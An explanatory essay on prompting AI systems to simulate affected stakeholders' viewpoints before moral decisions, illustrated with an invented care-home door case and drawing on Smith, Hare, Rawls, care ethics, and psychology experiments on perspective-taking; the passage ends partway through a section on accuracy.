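# Simulating the Viewpoints of Affected Stakeholders in AI Ethical Deliberation

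## How a model is given a stakeholder's viewpoint before it decides

Before an AI system makes a decision with moral weight, it can simulate stakeholders' viewpoints by describing how they see the matter or by answering as if it were one of them. A stakeholder is anyone whose interests the decision affects, whether or not they take part in it. This includes a patient who cannot speak and a relative in another town who does not know a decision is being made. People have long given each other similar advice, to put themselves in the other person's place. A few sentences of text are enough to prompt current AI systems to do this.

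Most of these systems run on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of documents, then train it further on conversations until its continuations read as helpful answers. Any information about a particular case that the model did not learn in training has to be in the prompt, the text it receives at the time of use. The system prompt is the part that an operator, the company or person building a product on the model, writes ahead of the conversation, and users often cannot see it. Under *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, operators may supply instructions, information or a persona.

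A persona is the character a model presents, with its traits and manner. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an author. Continuing a story about two rival colleagues requires some working picture of what each of them wants, so the first stage of training leaves the model able to simulate many characters. The later stage selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users normally deal with. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, but it makes sense of the familiar observation that a line of text can change who seems to be answering. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers, recommends setting a role in the system prompt and adds that even a single sentence makes a difference.

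A role instruction is text that tells a model whose viewpoint to imagine or whose part to take. The baseline is the same model's answer to the same case without a role instruction.

### From a list of people to a decision

In an invented case, an AI system controls the doors of a care home. At six in the morning, a resident with dementia stands at the garden door and wants to go for a walk. His daughter fears he will fall and has asked the home not to let him out alone. The only caretaker on shift is helping someone else out of bed. The system can open the door, keep it locked, or keep it locked for now and call the caretaker.

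The model first lists the stakeholders. The story already has four people, counting the one the caretaker is helping out of bed, but the list should include others. The prompt in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) has the model name the decision-maker and everyone whose interests or rights the decision affects, including bystanders. The model must name at least five stakeholders and give a specific gain or loss for each. It must then trace every option at least two steps forward, mentioning each stakeholder along the way, list what it does not know, and commit to a decision. In the care home, a minimum of five would probably lead the model to include the woman down the corridor whose bell goes unanswered while the caretaker is in the garden. A fixed minimum can also pad the list with stakeholders who have only a remote interest, such as an insurer, but leaving someone out is worse because later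 steps are unlikely to bring that person back in.

Next the model writes a viewpoint for each person on the list. In *Think Twice* (2023), an early version of this step, the model first cuts the story down to the events a given character knows about, then answers a question from that reduced story. The cut matters in the garden door example because the resident does not know that only one caretaker is on shift, and the daughter, asleep at home, does not know that her father is up. Other designs are more structured. In *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025), the model labels each perspective with a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a stakeholder, then writes a moral comment of about 180 words from it.

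*Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* (2025) uses a minimal method, in which the experimenters begin the model's answer with "Let's put ourselves in {name}'s shoes" and the model continues from there. Like the method in *Think Twice*, it was designed for questions about what a character thinks or feels, not for moral choices. It also requires access to the start of the model's answer, which some developers have withdrawn. According to Anthropic, Claude models from version 4.6 onward reject requests that supply the beginning of the final answer, so with those models the sentence would have to go into the instruction.

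The viewpoints then go back to the model as text that it reads before it decides. If the model wrote them earlier in the same answer, they are already in the text it is continuing. If separate runs produced them, the operator's software has to paste them into a new prompt with the facts of the case. Either way, the simulated daughter can influence the decision about the garden door only through this text, even when a line such as "keep him inside" has the form of a command. Anthropic wants a Claude model that directs other copies of itself to treat whatever they return as information. It also distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude should give weight to from those whose interests it should give weight to. The daughter's interests count in this decision, but a simulation of her can't establish whether her instructions do, because that depends on what the home has agreed with her.

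In the last step, the model makes its decision. It may read the viewpoints before answering, or it may answer first, read them, and then keep or revise its answer. The second method gives two answers to compare, but a model may change its answer merely because it was asked to reconsider. Several simulated stakeholders who debate or vote on the decision form a panel.

### Four operations behind the word "perspective"

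*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt that includes the step "evaluate from multiple perspectives". The researchers chose this wording because it names no ethical theory, though they ask whether it still invites the model to weigh costs and benefits. The instruction is also vague, and a model could reasonably follow it in any of four ways.

| Operation | What the model does | Sample instruction for the care home |
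|---|---|---|
| Imagine-other | Keeps its own identity and describes how another person sees and feels about the situation | "Describe how the resident sees the locked door and what he feels. Then decide." |
| Imagine-self | Asks how it would feel if it were in the other person's position | "Imagine that you wanted to walk in the garden and found the door locked. How would you feel? Then decide." |
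| Role adoption | Answers in the first person as the stakeholder and gives that person's verdict | "You are the resident's daughter. Should the door open?" |
| Group estimate | Predicts what share of a group would hold a view, without speaking as a member | "What percentage of relatives of people with dementia would want the door kept locked?" |

The imagine-other and imagine-self instructions come from experiments on people. *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane, 2020) reprints the instructions that Batson, Early and Salvarani gave in 1997 to people who were about to hear a broadcast interview. The imagine-other version told listeners to imagine how the person interviewed felt, and the imagine-self version told them to imagine how they themselves would feel in that person's situation. A contrasting version told them to stay objective and detached.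 The first two are easy to mix. In this reprint, the imagine-self version ends by telling listeners to concentrate on how the person interviewed feels, which is the imagine-other instruction.

In the garden door case, the model uses imagine-other to picture the resident's morning as he might live it. The garden is quiet, he is awake and dressed, and a door will not open for a reason that nobody has told him or that he has forgotten. Waiting now looks harmful, because half an hour at a locked door may cause him real distress. The model also considers that the caretaker cannot be in two places and would have to answer for a fall, and that the daughter would be the one to get the phone call. It does not speak as any of them and can compare the three accounts. However, much of the detail is guesswork. If the model writes that the man has always been an early riser, and the care notes do not mention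 it, the decision will rest partly on an invention.

An imagine-self answer raises two other relevant points, the indignity of being an adult behind a locked door and the wish for an explanation. But the model is likely to imagine someone who could hear "the door opens at seven" and remember it, so the answer leaves out the dementia. It is also unclear who the "self" would be. Marks and colleagues report that when a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". They trace such language to the human characters in the training text. An imagine-self answer probably describes a generic healthy person at the door rather than the resident or the model.

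When a model adopts a stakeholder's role, it gives a verdict as well as reasons. As the daughter, it may bring up her fear, her distance from the home, and what the staff promised when her father moved in, and conclude that the door should stay shut. As the caretaker, it may mention the resident she is lifting and ask for twenty minutes. As the father, it may just want to go out. Each verdict represents only one party, and the operator still has to decide how the system uses it. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) used this kind of wording in an experiment on moral dilemmas. The prompt was "Imagine that you are the narrator of the following moral dilemma", with a matching version for the narrator's opponent. The researchers expected the model to shift blame onto whichever party it was not playing. Partiality is this kind of shift in judgement in favour of the party whose viewpoint the model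 takes.

A group estimate predicts a group's average judgement of an item. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) write this average as f(x, g) = E[Y(x)], where Y(x) is the judgement, on a scale from 0 to 1, that a randomly chosen member of group g would give on item x. Their items were online comments, and a typical question was what percentage of women would find a given comment toxic. In the care home, x could be the proposal to keep the door locked at six, with 1 for a relative who agrees and 0 for one who does not. If 140 of every 200 relatives would agree, the correct estimate is 70 per cent. That figure shows that the daughter's fear is common among other families, but it does not include their reasons or how steady this particular man is on his feet.

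An operator who wants to know what relatives think should ask the model to estimate the percentage who would give each answer, rather than have it play a typical relative. Amin and colleagues point out that simulating individuals is harder than estimating a group's average opinion, because the simulated members would have to reproduce the whole spread of opinion in the group. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) suggests how much the two methods' results can differ. It had three models respond as a typical member of a given country's population, and compared the percentages each model wrote out for the possible answers with the answer it would actually output. On 37 per cent of the questions, which came from the World Values Survey, the option with the highest written percentage was not the one the model would output. The written percentages were also closer in shape to real opinion,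 whereas the probabilities behind the models' own answers were concentrated on one or two options.

### Giving the model an office, or a theory

The sentence "you are the caretaker on duty" can call for role adoption, where the model reports what the caretaker would say, or it can appoint the model to the job. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the philosopher Michael Hardimon, who holds that role obligations attach to the positions people occupy in a social structure. Imagining the caretaker's viewpoint may lead the model to mention her tired back, but it gives the model no such obligations. If the model is given her job, it has to protect residents and follow rules, and it can fail at both. The door system in the care home already has a job, because somebody put it in charge of the doors, and it keeps that job whichever stakeholder it imagines.

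The wording of a model's assigned role can vary in ways that have nothing to do with anyone's viewpoint. In the agent prompts of *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), the role description can include a notice that the agent bears full responsibility for its decisions, or a notice that final authority rests with the user. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates three questions about someone who could report wrongdoing: "Is it right to report?", "Do people report?" and "Do you report?" In the care-home example, these would become whether opening the door is right, whether caretakers open it, and whether the system opens it. A model could give different answers to all three without considering how the situation looks to the man in the corridor.

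*ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models a job in a fictional world, placing each in the position of an android in the video game *Detroit: Become Human* without any moral rules, and recorded their choices. Three quarters of the models chose significantly differently in the game scenes than in text-only abstractions of those scenes. The game also adds pictures, dialogue and memory, so nobody can attribute the difference to the job alone, but the result is a reason not to treat findings about models in a job as findings about imagined viewpoints.

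An ethical theory gives the model a rule for weighing considerations but does not specify whose considerations they are. Under a utilitarian instruction, the door system would weigh the chance and harm of a fall against the good of the walk. Under a deontological one, it would look for duties, perhaps a duty not to confine an adult without cause. In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) use one family of prompts for stakeholder analysis and another that pairs a system of values with a theory such as care ethics. Many prompts mix stakeholders and theories. The labels in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* include both a stakeholder and an ethical framework, and the "virtue ethics" text in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* lists loyalty and obedience among the core virtues, which seem to describe a job more than a theory. If a model changes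 its answer after reading such a prompt, the experimenter cannot tell which part of the prompt caused the change.

### Three routes to a different choice

Suppose the door system keeps the door locked at baseline, but after a role instruction it calls the caretaker and opens the door once she arrives. The instruction could have caused this change in three ways.

The role instruction may have led the model to a consideration missing from its baseline answer. Perhaps that answer covered falls and staffing but never mentioned that a man left standing at a locked door may become frightened or look for another way out. If so, the role instruction only helped the model find a fact, and an operator should see the same change after adding that fact to the case in one plain sentence, without the role instruction.

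The instruction may instead have changed the weight of a consideration that was already there. The baseline answer mentioned the resident's distress in half a line, and a full paragraph about his morning then made it count for more. This is an improvement only if the baseline answer gave his distress too little weight. The extra weight may come only from the paragraph's length or vividness, which an operator can check by giving the caretaker and the daughter paragraphs as long and vivid as his.

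The remaining possibility is that the instruction changed the character that is answering. According to Marks and colleagues, the Assistant's traits largely explain how an AI assistant behaves. Role adoption replaces the Assistant with another character, which may have traits that nobody requested. A simulated caretaker might be more willing than the Assistant to bend a house rule, or more afraid of blame, and either trait could change whether the door opens even if the facts and interests in the case stayed the same. Role adoption is the most likely to cause this, and an appointment to an office may have a similar effect. A group estimate is the least likely, because the model never speaks as a member of the group. To test for a change of character, an operator can have the model write the caretaker's statement in one run and give it to the ordinary Assistant as a plain document in another.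 If the Assistant reads the same words and still keeps the door locked, that change probably made the difference.

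## Why taking another's place might improve a moral judgement

A role instruction can change a decision without improving it. The argument that it should bring an improvement has four premises:

1. Decisions go wrong partly because the decider misses some people's interests or gives them too little weight.
2. Taking up each stakeholder's position brings those interests into view.
3. The imagined position resembles the real one.
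4. The decider can then step back and weigh all the positions fairly.

Someone who accepts all four premises has reason to expect that taking another's place will improve decisions on average. If the imagined viewpoints didn't resemble the real ones, the decider would be weighing interests that nobody has. The decider also has to step back from the imagined positions, because otherwise the one imagined last or most vividly would probably prevail. Adam Smith came close to holding all four premises in the eighteenth century, and much of the later dispute is about the resemblance and the weighing.

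### Smith's third person

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith compared moral judgement with eyesight. From his desk, a landscape of woods and distant mountains seemed only to cover his small window. He could compare its size with that of the room only by imagining himself at a spot about equally far from both. Similarly, a small loss of one's own looks larger than a stranger's ruin. Smith imagined a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. The man would express sorrow, reflect on how precarious life is, and then sleep soundly, but the prospect of losing his little finger the next day would keep him awake. He already knows about the deaths, so more information would not correct his error, which is to give them too little weight compared with his finger.

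Smith was sure that the same man would not let a hundred million people die to save his finger. He thought benevolence was too weak to stop him and that conscience would. Smith pictured conscience as an impartial spectator, a third person with no particular connection to either side. When our interests oppose another person's, we have to look at both "neither from our own place nor yet from his" but from the spectator's. Smith wrote that people who judge their own conduct divide themselves into a judge and a person judged. The step back in the fourth premise comes from this idea. On this view, a door system that imagines only the daughter's fear has exchanged one partial view for another. Smith also limited the demand to conduct that affects other people, and thought it absurd to grieve constantly over strangers whom we can neither help nor harm.

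Smith gave two accounts of how people imagine another person's situation. Early in the book, he wrote that we have no direct experience of what others feel and can only conceive what we ourselves would feel in their situation, which is imagine-self. Near the end, he described someone consoling a friend who has lost an only son. The consoler imagines what he would suffer if he really were the bereaved man, changing "persons and characters" as well as circumstances, rather than what he, with his own character and profession, would suffer if he had a son who died. This is nearer to imagine-other. Ben-Moshe (2021), in *Comprehensive or Political Liberalism?*, connects the two passages by arguing that people can fully achieve the second kind of sympathy only once they have reached the impartial spectator's standpoint. If so, stepping back also makes the imagining more accurate, and a procedure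 that leaves stepping back to the very end does it too late to have this benefit.

### Every position in turn

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the philosopher R. M. Hare tested moral judgements by imagining a change of places. He argued that anyone who calls an act right must also call it right in every case with the same general features, including one in which he is on the receiving end and has the other person's preferences. In one of his examples, a driver wants to move a bicycle so that he can park. The driver works out how much the cyclist would mind, then imagines being the cyclist, with the cyclist's wishes. According to Hare, he cannot fully represent those wishes without coming to want, just as strongly, that the bicycle stay put if he were ever in the cyclist's position. He now has both desires himself and can follow the stronger.

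When more people are involved, the driver repeats the exercise for each of them. If sᵢ(a) is the strength of person i's preference for option a, negative if they oppose it, he chooses the option with the largest total s₁(a) + s₂(a) + … + sₙ(a). Hare insists on using the other person's preferences, which corrects a common fault in the question "how would you like it?" Someone who would happily wait half an hour at a locked door learns little about the resident's preferences by asking himself that question.

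Lawrence Kohlberg, a psychologist who sorted people's moral reasoning into stages, put a similar exercise at the top of his scale and called it ideal role-taking. In his best-known dilemma, a woman is dying, a druggist charges more for the drug than her husband Heinz can pay, and Heinz considers stealing it. The reasoner takes the place of each person in turn, lists the claim each would make, and asks whether they would still press it without knowing which of the three they would be. The druggist would have to give up his claim to the price, since he might turn out to be the dying woman. She could still press her claim to life, and Kohlberg calls such a claim "reversible". His exercise would therefore exclude a strong preference for something unfair, which Hare would include in his total.

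Kohlberg thought that the later stages of moral development were morally better as well as more complex. A philosophical critique of this view, *Summary and conclusion*, accepts that some kinds of moral thinking need a particular cognitive ability, but denies that this makes thinking at the highest cognitive stage morally superior. Similarly, a language model can write an elaborate exchange of roles on request, but this skill is not evidence that its moral judgement is better.

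### Rawls and the removal of knowledge

Hare and Kohlberg both have the decider imagine themselves in more people's positions. The American philosopher John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, sought impartiality by removing knowledge instead. He imagined people choosing principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance. They don't know their own class, talents, idea of a good life, attitude to risk or generation, but they do know the general facts of economics, politics and psychology. They are indifferent to one another's interests, and each wants as large a share as possible of goods useful in almost any life, such as liberty and opportunity. Because they can't tell which principles would favour them, each has to consider every position. Rawls thought that self-concern combined with ignorance had much the same effect as benevolence, and was simpler to reason about.

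In the care home, a system that followed Hare would work through the morning as the resident, the daughter and the caretaker each experience it. A system that followed Rawls would leave out their particulars and look for a rule about locked doors that someone would accept without knowing which of the three he would be. People behind Rawls's veil of ignorance don't know the facts that distinguish them, so they all find the same arguments convincing. They therefore don't bargain, and Rawls said that one person picked at random could stand for the rest. He added that anyone can simulate the deliberation at any time by reasoning within its restrictions, so it doesn't require a talent for imagining how other people feel.

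The care home is a loose application of the veil, which Rawls designed for choosing the principles behind a society's main institutions. The veil also hides facts needed to decide what to do on a particular morning, such as how steady the man is on his feet and how soon the caretaker will be free. Rawls lifted the veil in stages once the parties had chosen their principles. An operator could similarly choose a door policy behind the veil, then give the system full information to apply it.

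### What a caretaker might notice

In 1982 the psychologist Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, objected that his scale undervalued moral thinking that starts from relationships and responsibility for particular people. Care ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that developed around this objection, gives a reason to expect that someone who looks after a person will notice things an impartial judge misses.

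In *Caring* (1984), Nel Noddings described two changes in a person who cares for someone. She becomes absorbed in the other person's situation, which Noddings called engrossment, and her energy shifts from her own projects to the other's. Noddings distinguished this from putting oneself in the other's shoes, because the carer takes in what the other person shows her rather than projecting her own feelings into the situation. On Noddings's account, caring is incomplete until the other person responds. The carer can use that response to correct her mistakes, as when she offers a resident his coat, sees him pull away, and tries something else. A simulated carer can't correct itself this way unless somebody reports the other person's response.

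Sara Ruddick, in *Maternal Thinking* (1989), traced this kind of knowledge to work. Anyone who raises a child, man or woman, has to keep it alive, help it grow and make it acceptable to the people around it. These demands conflict every day, and people who try to meet them develop habits of attention that outsiders lack. Caring for old people makes similar demands. A caretaker has to keep a resident from falling but also keep him walking, because a resident who never goes out soon loses the strength to do so. If she has opened the door for him forty times, she may know that he goes as far as the bench and turns round. The instruction "you are the caretaker" does not include that knowledge, which is in her head and perhaps in the care notes.

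In *The Generalized and the Concrete Other*, an essay on the dispute between Gilligan and Kohlberg, Seyla Benhabib names the contrast with the impartial judge. A generalized other is a person seen as having the same rights and duties as everybody else, while a concrete other is an individual seen as having a particular history, needs and emotional make-up. As a generalized other, the resident is an adult whom nobody may confine without good reason, and as a concrete other he is the man who turns round at the bench.

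Benhabib used the distinction against Rawls and Kohlberg. Exchanging places with someone requires knowing who they are, so a reasoner who has set aside everything particular about the other person cannot do it. In the philosopher Nancy Fraser's summary, a theory that demands reversible judgements can meet its own standard only through dialogue with concrete others, not through one person reasoning alone. Fraser did not fully accept every step of the argument. It is strong for a single decision about one person but weaker for a general rule, because the decider cannot know every individual and close attention to one can lead to neglect of the others.

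Benhabib wanted to keep equal rights, and a judgement can attend to detail and still be impartial. Thacher, in *The Perception of Value*, reads Smith as saying that moral understanding requires emotional reactions to richly described cases, preferably ones in which the observer has nothing at stake. An outsider who knows what the caretaker knows but does not share her workload would be well placed to reach that understanding.

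### Weighing positions without merging people

Rawls's main objection concerns the fourth premise. He described a sympathetic spectator who, like Hare's decider, imagines himself in each person's place in turn. The pains he imagines cancel the pleasures, and his approval corresponds to what remains. Suppose that permanently locking the garden door would reduce the resident's satisfaction by 10 units and spare twelve relatives and staff a worry worth 1 unit each. The net gain is 12 − 10 = 2 units, so the spectator would approve.

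Weighing losses against gains is ordinary prudence within one life. The utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart, whom Rawls quotes, asked why it is rational to accept the pain of a dentist's visit to prevent one's own toothache, but not to choose pain like the dentist's for Jones to spare Robinson pain like the toothache. Rawls answered that Jones and Robinson are two people. In the care home, the resident bears the loss while others gain, and a spectator who has merged all their desires into one system can no longer see that. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

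Hare thought the charge unfair. In *Rights, utility, and universalization* (1984), his reply to the philosopher J. L. Mackie, he found it mysterious that critics who value a right to equal concern object when utilitarians give equal weight to everyone's equal interests. The resident's loss did count in the sum, at ten times the weight of any single worry. This shows that nobody ignored him, but Rawls wanted him to have a reason to accept the result, and being counted does not give him one.

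Ben-Moshe's better reply is that a spectator can consider every position without adding up everyone's interests. Smith's spectator compares each person's interests in the context of that person's own perspective, and Smith rejected some trade-offs that maximising the total would allow. He wrote that a poor man may not steal from a rich one, even if the theft would help the thief more than it hurt the victim. Rawls himself considered a version of sympathy that keeps people distinct. In this thought experiment, taken from Thomas Nagel, someone chooses principles knowing that he will split into all the members of society and live each life separately. Rawls thought his own principles seemed more plausible in this case than maximising the total, though he was still unsure what such a person would decide.

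Sympathy brings in the competing claims without any principle for settling them. Benevolence is "at a loss", in Rawls's phrase, when the people it cares about want incompatible things. Ben-Moshe accepts that sympathy is not enough and suggests that people who adopt the impartial standpoint would have to agree on principles, but does not claim to have derived specific ones. The fourth premise therefore holds only if the decider has a fair rule for settling conflicts from another source. An operator could supply one, for instance that the home may not restrict a resident's freedom merely to save other people worry. If the prompt just tells the model to consider everyone, the model will still settle the conflict, but the operator may not learn which principle it used.

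### Whether anyone can reverse positions

According to *Seeing Oneself through the Eyes of the Other* (La Caze, 2020), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in *Asymmetrical Reciprocity* (1997) that we cannot understand other people's experiences by imagining ourselves in their place, because life histories and social positions differ too much. One of her examples was a survey behind Oregon's plan for rationing public health care, in which able-bodied people said they would rather be dead than use a wheelchair. She thought these respondents were reporting their own fears, and that people who use wheelchairs value their lives far more highly. Assuming that one can take another person's place can therefore do harm, because the decision-maker feels well informed and stops asking questions. Young proposed instead that we approach others with wonder, ask them questions and listen,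 on the assumption that there is something about their lives we do not yet know.

Smith had noticed a similar error without giving up on sympathy. People who see a man who has lost his reason feel anguish for him, though he "laughs and sings perhaps". They feel it because they imagine being in his condition while still able to judge it with their present reason. A mother imagining her sick baby's suffering adds her own dread of what may follow, but the baby feels only the discomfort of the moment. Similarly, an imagined version of the man at the garden door that leaves out his dementia may include a humiliation he does not feel, or omit a fright that he does.

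*Asymmetrical Reciprocity and Practical Agency* argues against Young on philosophical grounds, holding that recognising another person takes symmetry as well as asymmetry. A more practical reply is that the third premise needs less than what Young denied, because the imagined position has to match the real one only in the features on which the decision depends. We can predict that a man with dementia may become distressed if he pulls at a handle and the door does not move, even if we do not know what it is like to have dementia. Declining to imagine his position is not neutral either, since the decider then probably relies on their own view. Listening also has limits, because the resident may be unable to explain himself and even a good question starts from a guess about what might matter to the other person.

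The reply succeeds, but it turns the imagined position into a hypothesis that the decider should check against what the person says or does. It also reveals a tension between the premises, because imagination is likely to be least accurate for people whose lives differ most from the decider's, and these are often the people whose interests the decider had missed.

### The vivid individual

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2014) that entering into someone's feelings can make a decision less fair. He defined empathy as experiencing the world as others do, or as one thinks they do, and identified it with what Smith called sympathy. In his later book on the subject, quoted in the Claremont Review of Books, he compared empathy to a spotlight, which directs aid to where it is needed but has a narrow focus. Some of his main evidence, according to the Stanford Social Innovation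 Review's review of the book, is that donors give more to one specific person than to a large, abstract group. In the care home, the spotlight falls on the man at the door and misses the woman down the corridor whose bell goes unanswered.

People recognise some acts as wrong although they cannot point to a victim. Bloom's examples, in the 2016 Carnegie Council talk *Against Empathy*, were littering, cheating on taxes and contributing to climate change. Such cases limit the first two premises, because taking up positions one by one is a poor way to find a small harm to very many people that the decider may have overlooked.

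Defenders of the method can answer that Bloom was criticising shared feeling. He set aside cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what others think and want, although the two are hard to tell apart in his account, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Considering every stakeholder in turn also moves the spotlight, and describing them all equally fully would bring the woman down the corridor into it. Bloom's recipe for a good person, quoted in Yale Alumni Magazine's *Light & Verity*, combines distanced compassion with intelligence, self-control and a sense of justice. Smith's impartial spectator would fit that description fairly well, since Smith also thought that feeling for others was too weak and uneven to decide such matters.

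Bloom and the defenders still disagree about whether to imagine individuals at all. There is a good case for doing so when a decision affects four people in a building. But when a policy would slightly reduce the exercise of ten thousand residents, imagining one of them will distract the decider from the number affected, and it would be better to start by estimating the total effect.

### A decider that may feel nothing

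Whether language models feel anything is an open question, but even a model that feels nothing could in one sense take a person's perspective, by representing what that person knows, wants and stands to lose. Bloom's cognitive empathy involves no more than that, and neither does Rawls's veil, which anyone can apply by reasoning under restrictions. Hare's test also requires the decider to acquire a desire as strong as the other person's, a step that a system with no desires could only describe.

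Smith gives the most developed reasons for thinking that feeling matters. He argued that the first perceptions of right and wrong cannot come from reason, because reason can show that one thing leads to another but cannot make anything agreeable or disagreeable for its own sake. On this view, a mind that had never felt distress would have no starting point for moral judgement. But Smith also held that people make most of their moral judgements by general rules, which reason draws from many cases where people felt that something was right or wrong. He thought judgements would be very uncertain if they depended on feelings that change with health and mood. A language model has learned from a large record of such cases and rules, written by people who had feelings. It might use that record competently, just as a doctor who has never had a kidney stone can treat one as an emergency.

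Some philosophers hold that this leaves out knowledge of what it is like to undergo something, which only imagination can supply. If they are right, a model without experience lacks that knowledge, although it can pass on the testimony of people who have it. Testimony is probably enough for the first two premises. People can notice an overlooked interest when it is stated, and the truth of the statement doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine makes it. A model can therefore improve a decision by supplying a relevant reason, whether or not anything in the model resembles the resident's state of mind.

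Judging how much weight to give the resident's distress is harder than recognising that it matters. A person who watches him at the door gets some sense of how frightened he is, and her own reaction, however unreliable, is partly a response to him. A model working only from text can write "he is terrified" as easily as "he is a little restless", and the two sentences may lead to opposite decisions. The model can therefore identify his distress as a consideration by supplying reasons, but to weigh it, the model needs evidence about him, such as a care note, sensor data or the caretaker's report.

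## What perspective-taking instructions do to people

Psychologists have used perspective-taking instructions in experiments since at least 1969. These experiments measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse. Concern is how much someone cares about the person they imagine. Reduced prejudice is a less stereotyped or more favourable view of that person's group. Accuracy is how closely someone's beliefs about another person's thoughts and feelings match the real ones. Fairness is whether the resulting choice gives everyone their due, including people they did not imagine. One outcome can improve without the others. A new staff member at the care home could feel deeply for the man at the garden door and stop assuming that old people are stubborn. The same staff member could still misread why he wants to go out, and could leave the woman down the corridor waiting.

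### Concern

In *Perspective-Taking*, Batson, Early and Salvarani (1997) had 60 undergraduates listen to an invented radio interview with a young woman in serious need. They told 20 students to stay objective, 20 to imagine how the woman felt (imagine-other), and 20 to imagine how they would feel in her position (imagine-self). Both imagining groups reported more empathy than the objective group. The imagine-self group also reported more distress than either of the others.

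The two emotions are directed at different people. Daniel Batson, in the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), defines empathic concern as emotion felt for someone in need, such as sympathy or tenderness, and argues that it produces a wish to improve that person's life for its own sake. Listeners who imagine the young woman's feelings keep their attention on her, while those who imagine her troubles happening to them are partly upset for themselves. They can relieve that distress either by helping her or by turning off the radio.

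Researchers often express such results as g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. Compared with the objective group in the 1997 experiment, concern was 0.55 higher in the imagine-other group and 0.84 higher in the imagine-self group. With only 20 people in each group, both figures have a margin of error of about 0.6, so the experiment can't show which of the two imagine instructions produces more concern.

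It also had no group without an instruction, which matters because staying objective takes effort too and may push concern below its usual level. McAuliffe and colleagues therefore pooled 177 results from 85 papers and analysed each pair of conditions separately.

| Comparison | Results pooled | Difference in concern (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine-other against staying objective | 107 | 0.68 | 0.61 to 0.76 |
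| Imagine-self against staying objective | 17 | 0.56 | 0.37 to 0.75 |
| No instruction against staying objective | 13 | 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| Imagine-other against imagine-self | 19 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.21 |
| Imagine-other against no instruction | 18 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.17 |

Most of the apparent benefit of imagining comes from comparing it with trying to be objective. People already feel concern for someone in distress without any instruction, and trying to be objective reduces it. McAuliffe's preregistered 2018 experiment had more than 150 people in each group. On a scale from 1 to 7, average concern was 5.67 without an instruction and 5.07 among people trying to be objective, which gives g = (5.67 − 5.07) / 1.18 ≈ 0.51. Imagine-other instructions raised concern by only 0.19 over no instruction, and imagine-self instructions by 0.06.

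Even the large first figure in the table is probably too high. Of those 107 results, 84 per cent were statistically significant. That is more than studies of that size should produce, which suggests that some non-significant results were never published. Different corrections for this bias gave estimates from 0.05 to 0.67. McAuliffe and colleagues still think a medium-sized effect is likely, because the comparison between no instruction and staying objective points the same way. But a model given a role instruction should be compared with a model given none, and in the equivalent human comparison, imagining adds little or nothing. Most of the participants were students, and many of them learned about a single victim. An instruction might do more for victims whom people would otherwise ignore, but there is little evidence on this.

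### Prejudice

*Perspective-Taking* (Galinsky and Moskowitz, 2000) reports three experiments. In the first, 37 undergraduates saw a photograph of an elderly man and wrote about a day in his life. Some received no further instruction, some were told to avoid stereotypes, and the rest were told to write "as if you were that person, looking at the world through his eyes". Raters scored how stereotypical each essay was from 1 to 9. The average was 6.8 with no further instruction, 5.4 when students tried to avoid stereotypes, and 4.4 when they took the man's perspective.

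The students then decided as fast as they could whether strings of letters were words. Those who had tried to avoid stereotypes recognised words such as "lonely" and "stubborn" in 451 milliseconds, compared with 510 for the group given no instruction and 529 for the perspective-takers. Trying not to think of the stereotype had apparently kept it in mind, while taking the man's perspective had not.

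To find out why, the researchers ran a second experiment in which 82 students rated themselves on 90 traits, wrote the essay and later rated elderly people in general on the same traits. The perspective-takers gave elderly people lower scores on stereotypical traits such as "dependent", 3.99 out of 7 compared with 4.53 among students given no instruction. They also described elderly people as more like themselves, and once the researchers adjusted for this overlap, the difference in stereotyping was no longer significant. The instruction seems to have led students to picture themselves instead of a typical old man. Galinsky also reported evidence that the wording leads people to imagine how they themselves would feel, although its literal meaning is closer to adopting the other person's role.

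In the third experiment, 40 students learned that they tended to overestimate the number of dots on a screen. Students given no perspective-taking instruction rated fellow overestimators at 52.8 on a scale of good qualities and underestimators at 42.8. Students who had written about a day as an underestimator gave almost equal ratings, 47.8 and 47.0. The exercise raised ratings of the other group, as Galinsky and Moskowitz concluded, but more than half of the narrowing came from lower ratings of the students' own group. On a second measure, how favourably students understood each quality when it was applied to each group, most of the change was in how they saw the other group.

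These results suggest that perspective-taking reduces prejudice, at least in the short term and in written responses, but the groups were small, with ten students in each condition of the last experiment. The results also don't show that anyone came to understand elderly people better. A student who imagines an elderly man as vigorous and much like himself avoids the stereotype but may still be wrong about the man.

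### Accuracy, and the alternative of asking

Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, ran 25 experiments on whether taking someone's perspective improves insight into that person's mind. They also described several of the tests to 336 people, and about 68 per cent predicted that perspective-takers would do better.

The first 15 experiments used standard tests with right answers, such as naming the emotion in a photographed face, telling real smiles from fake ones and spotting lies. The main comparison involved 1,103 people. Those told to put themselves in the other person's place reported trying harder to do so, but they were slightly less accurate than people without the instruction, by 0.26 in the same kind of units as g. But only a few of the experiments found a significant loss, and on the fake-smile test, accuracy fell significantly in one experiment and rose significantly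 in the next.

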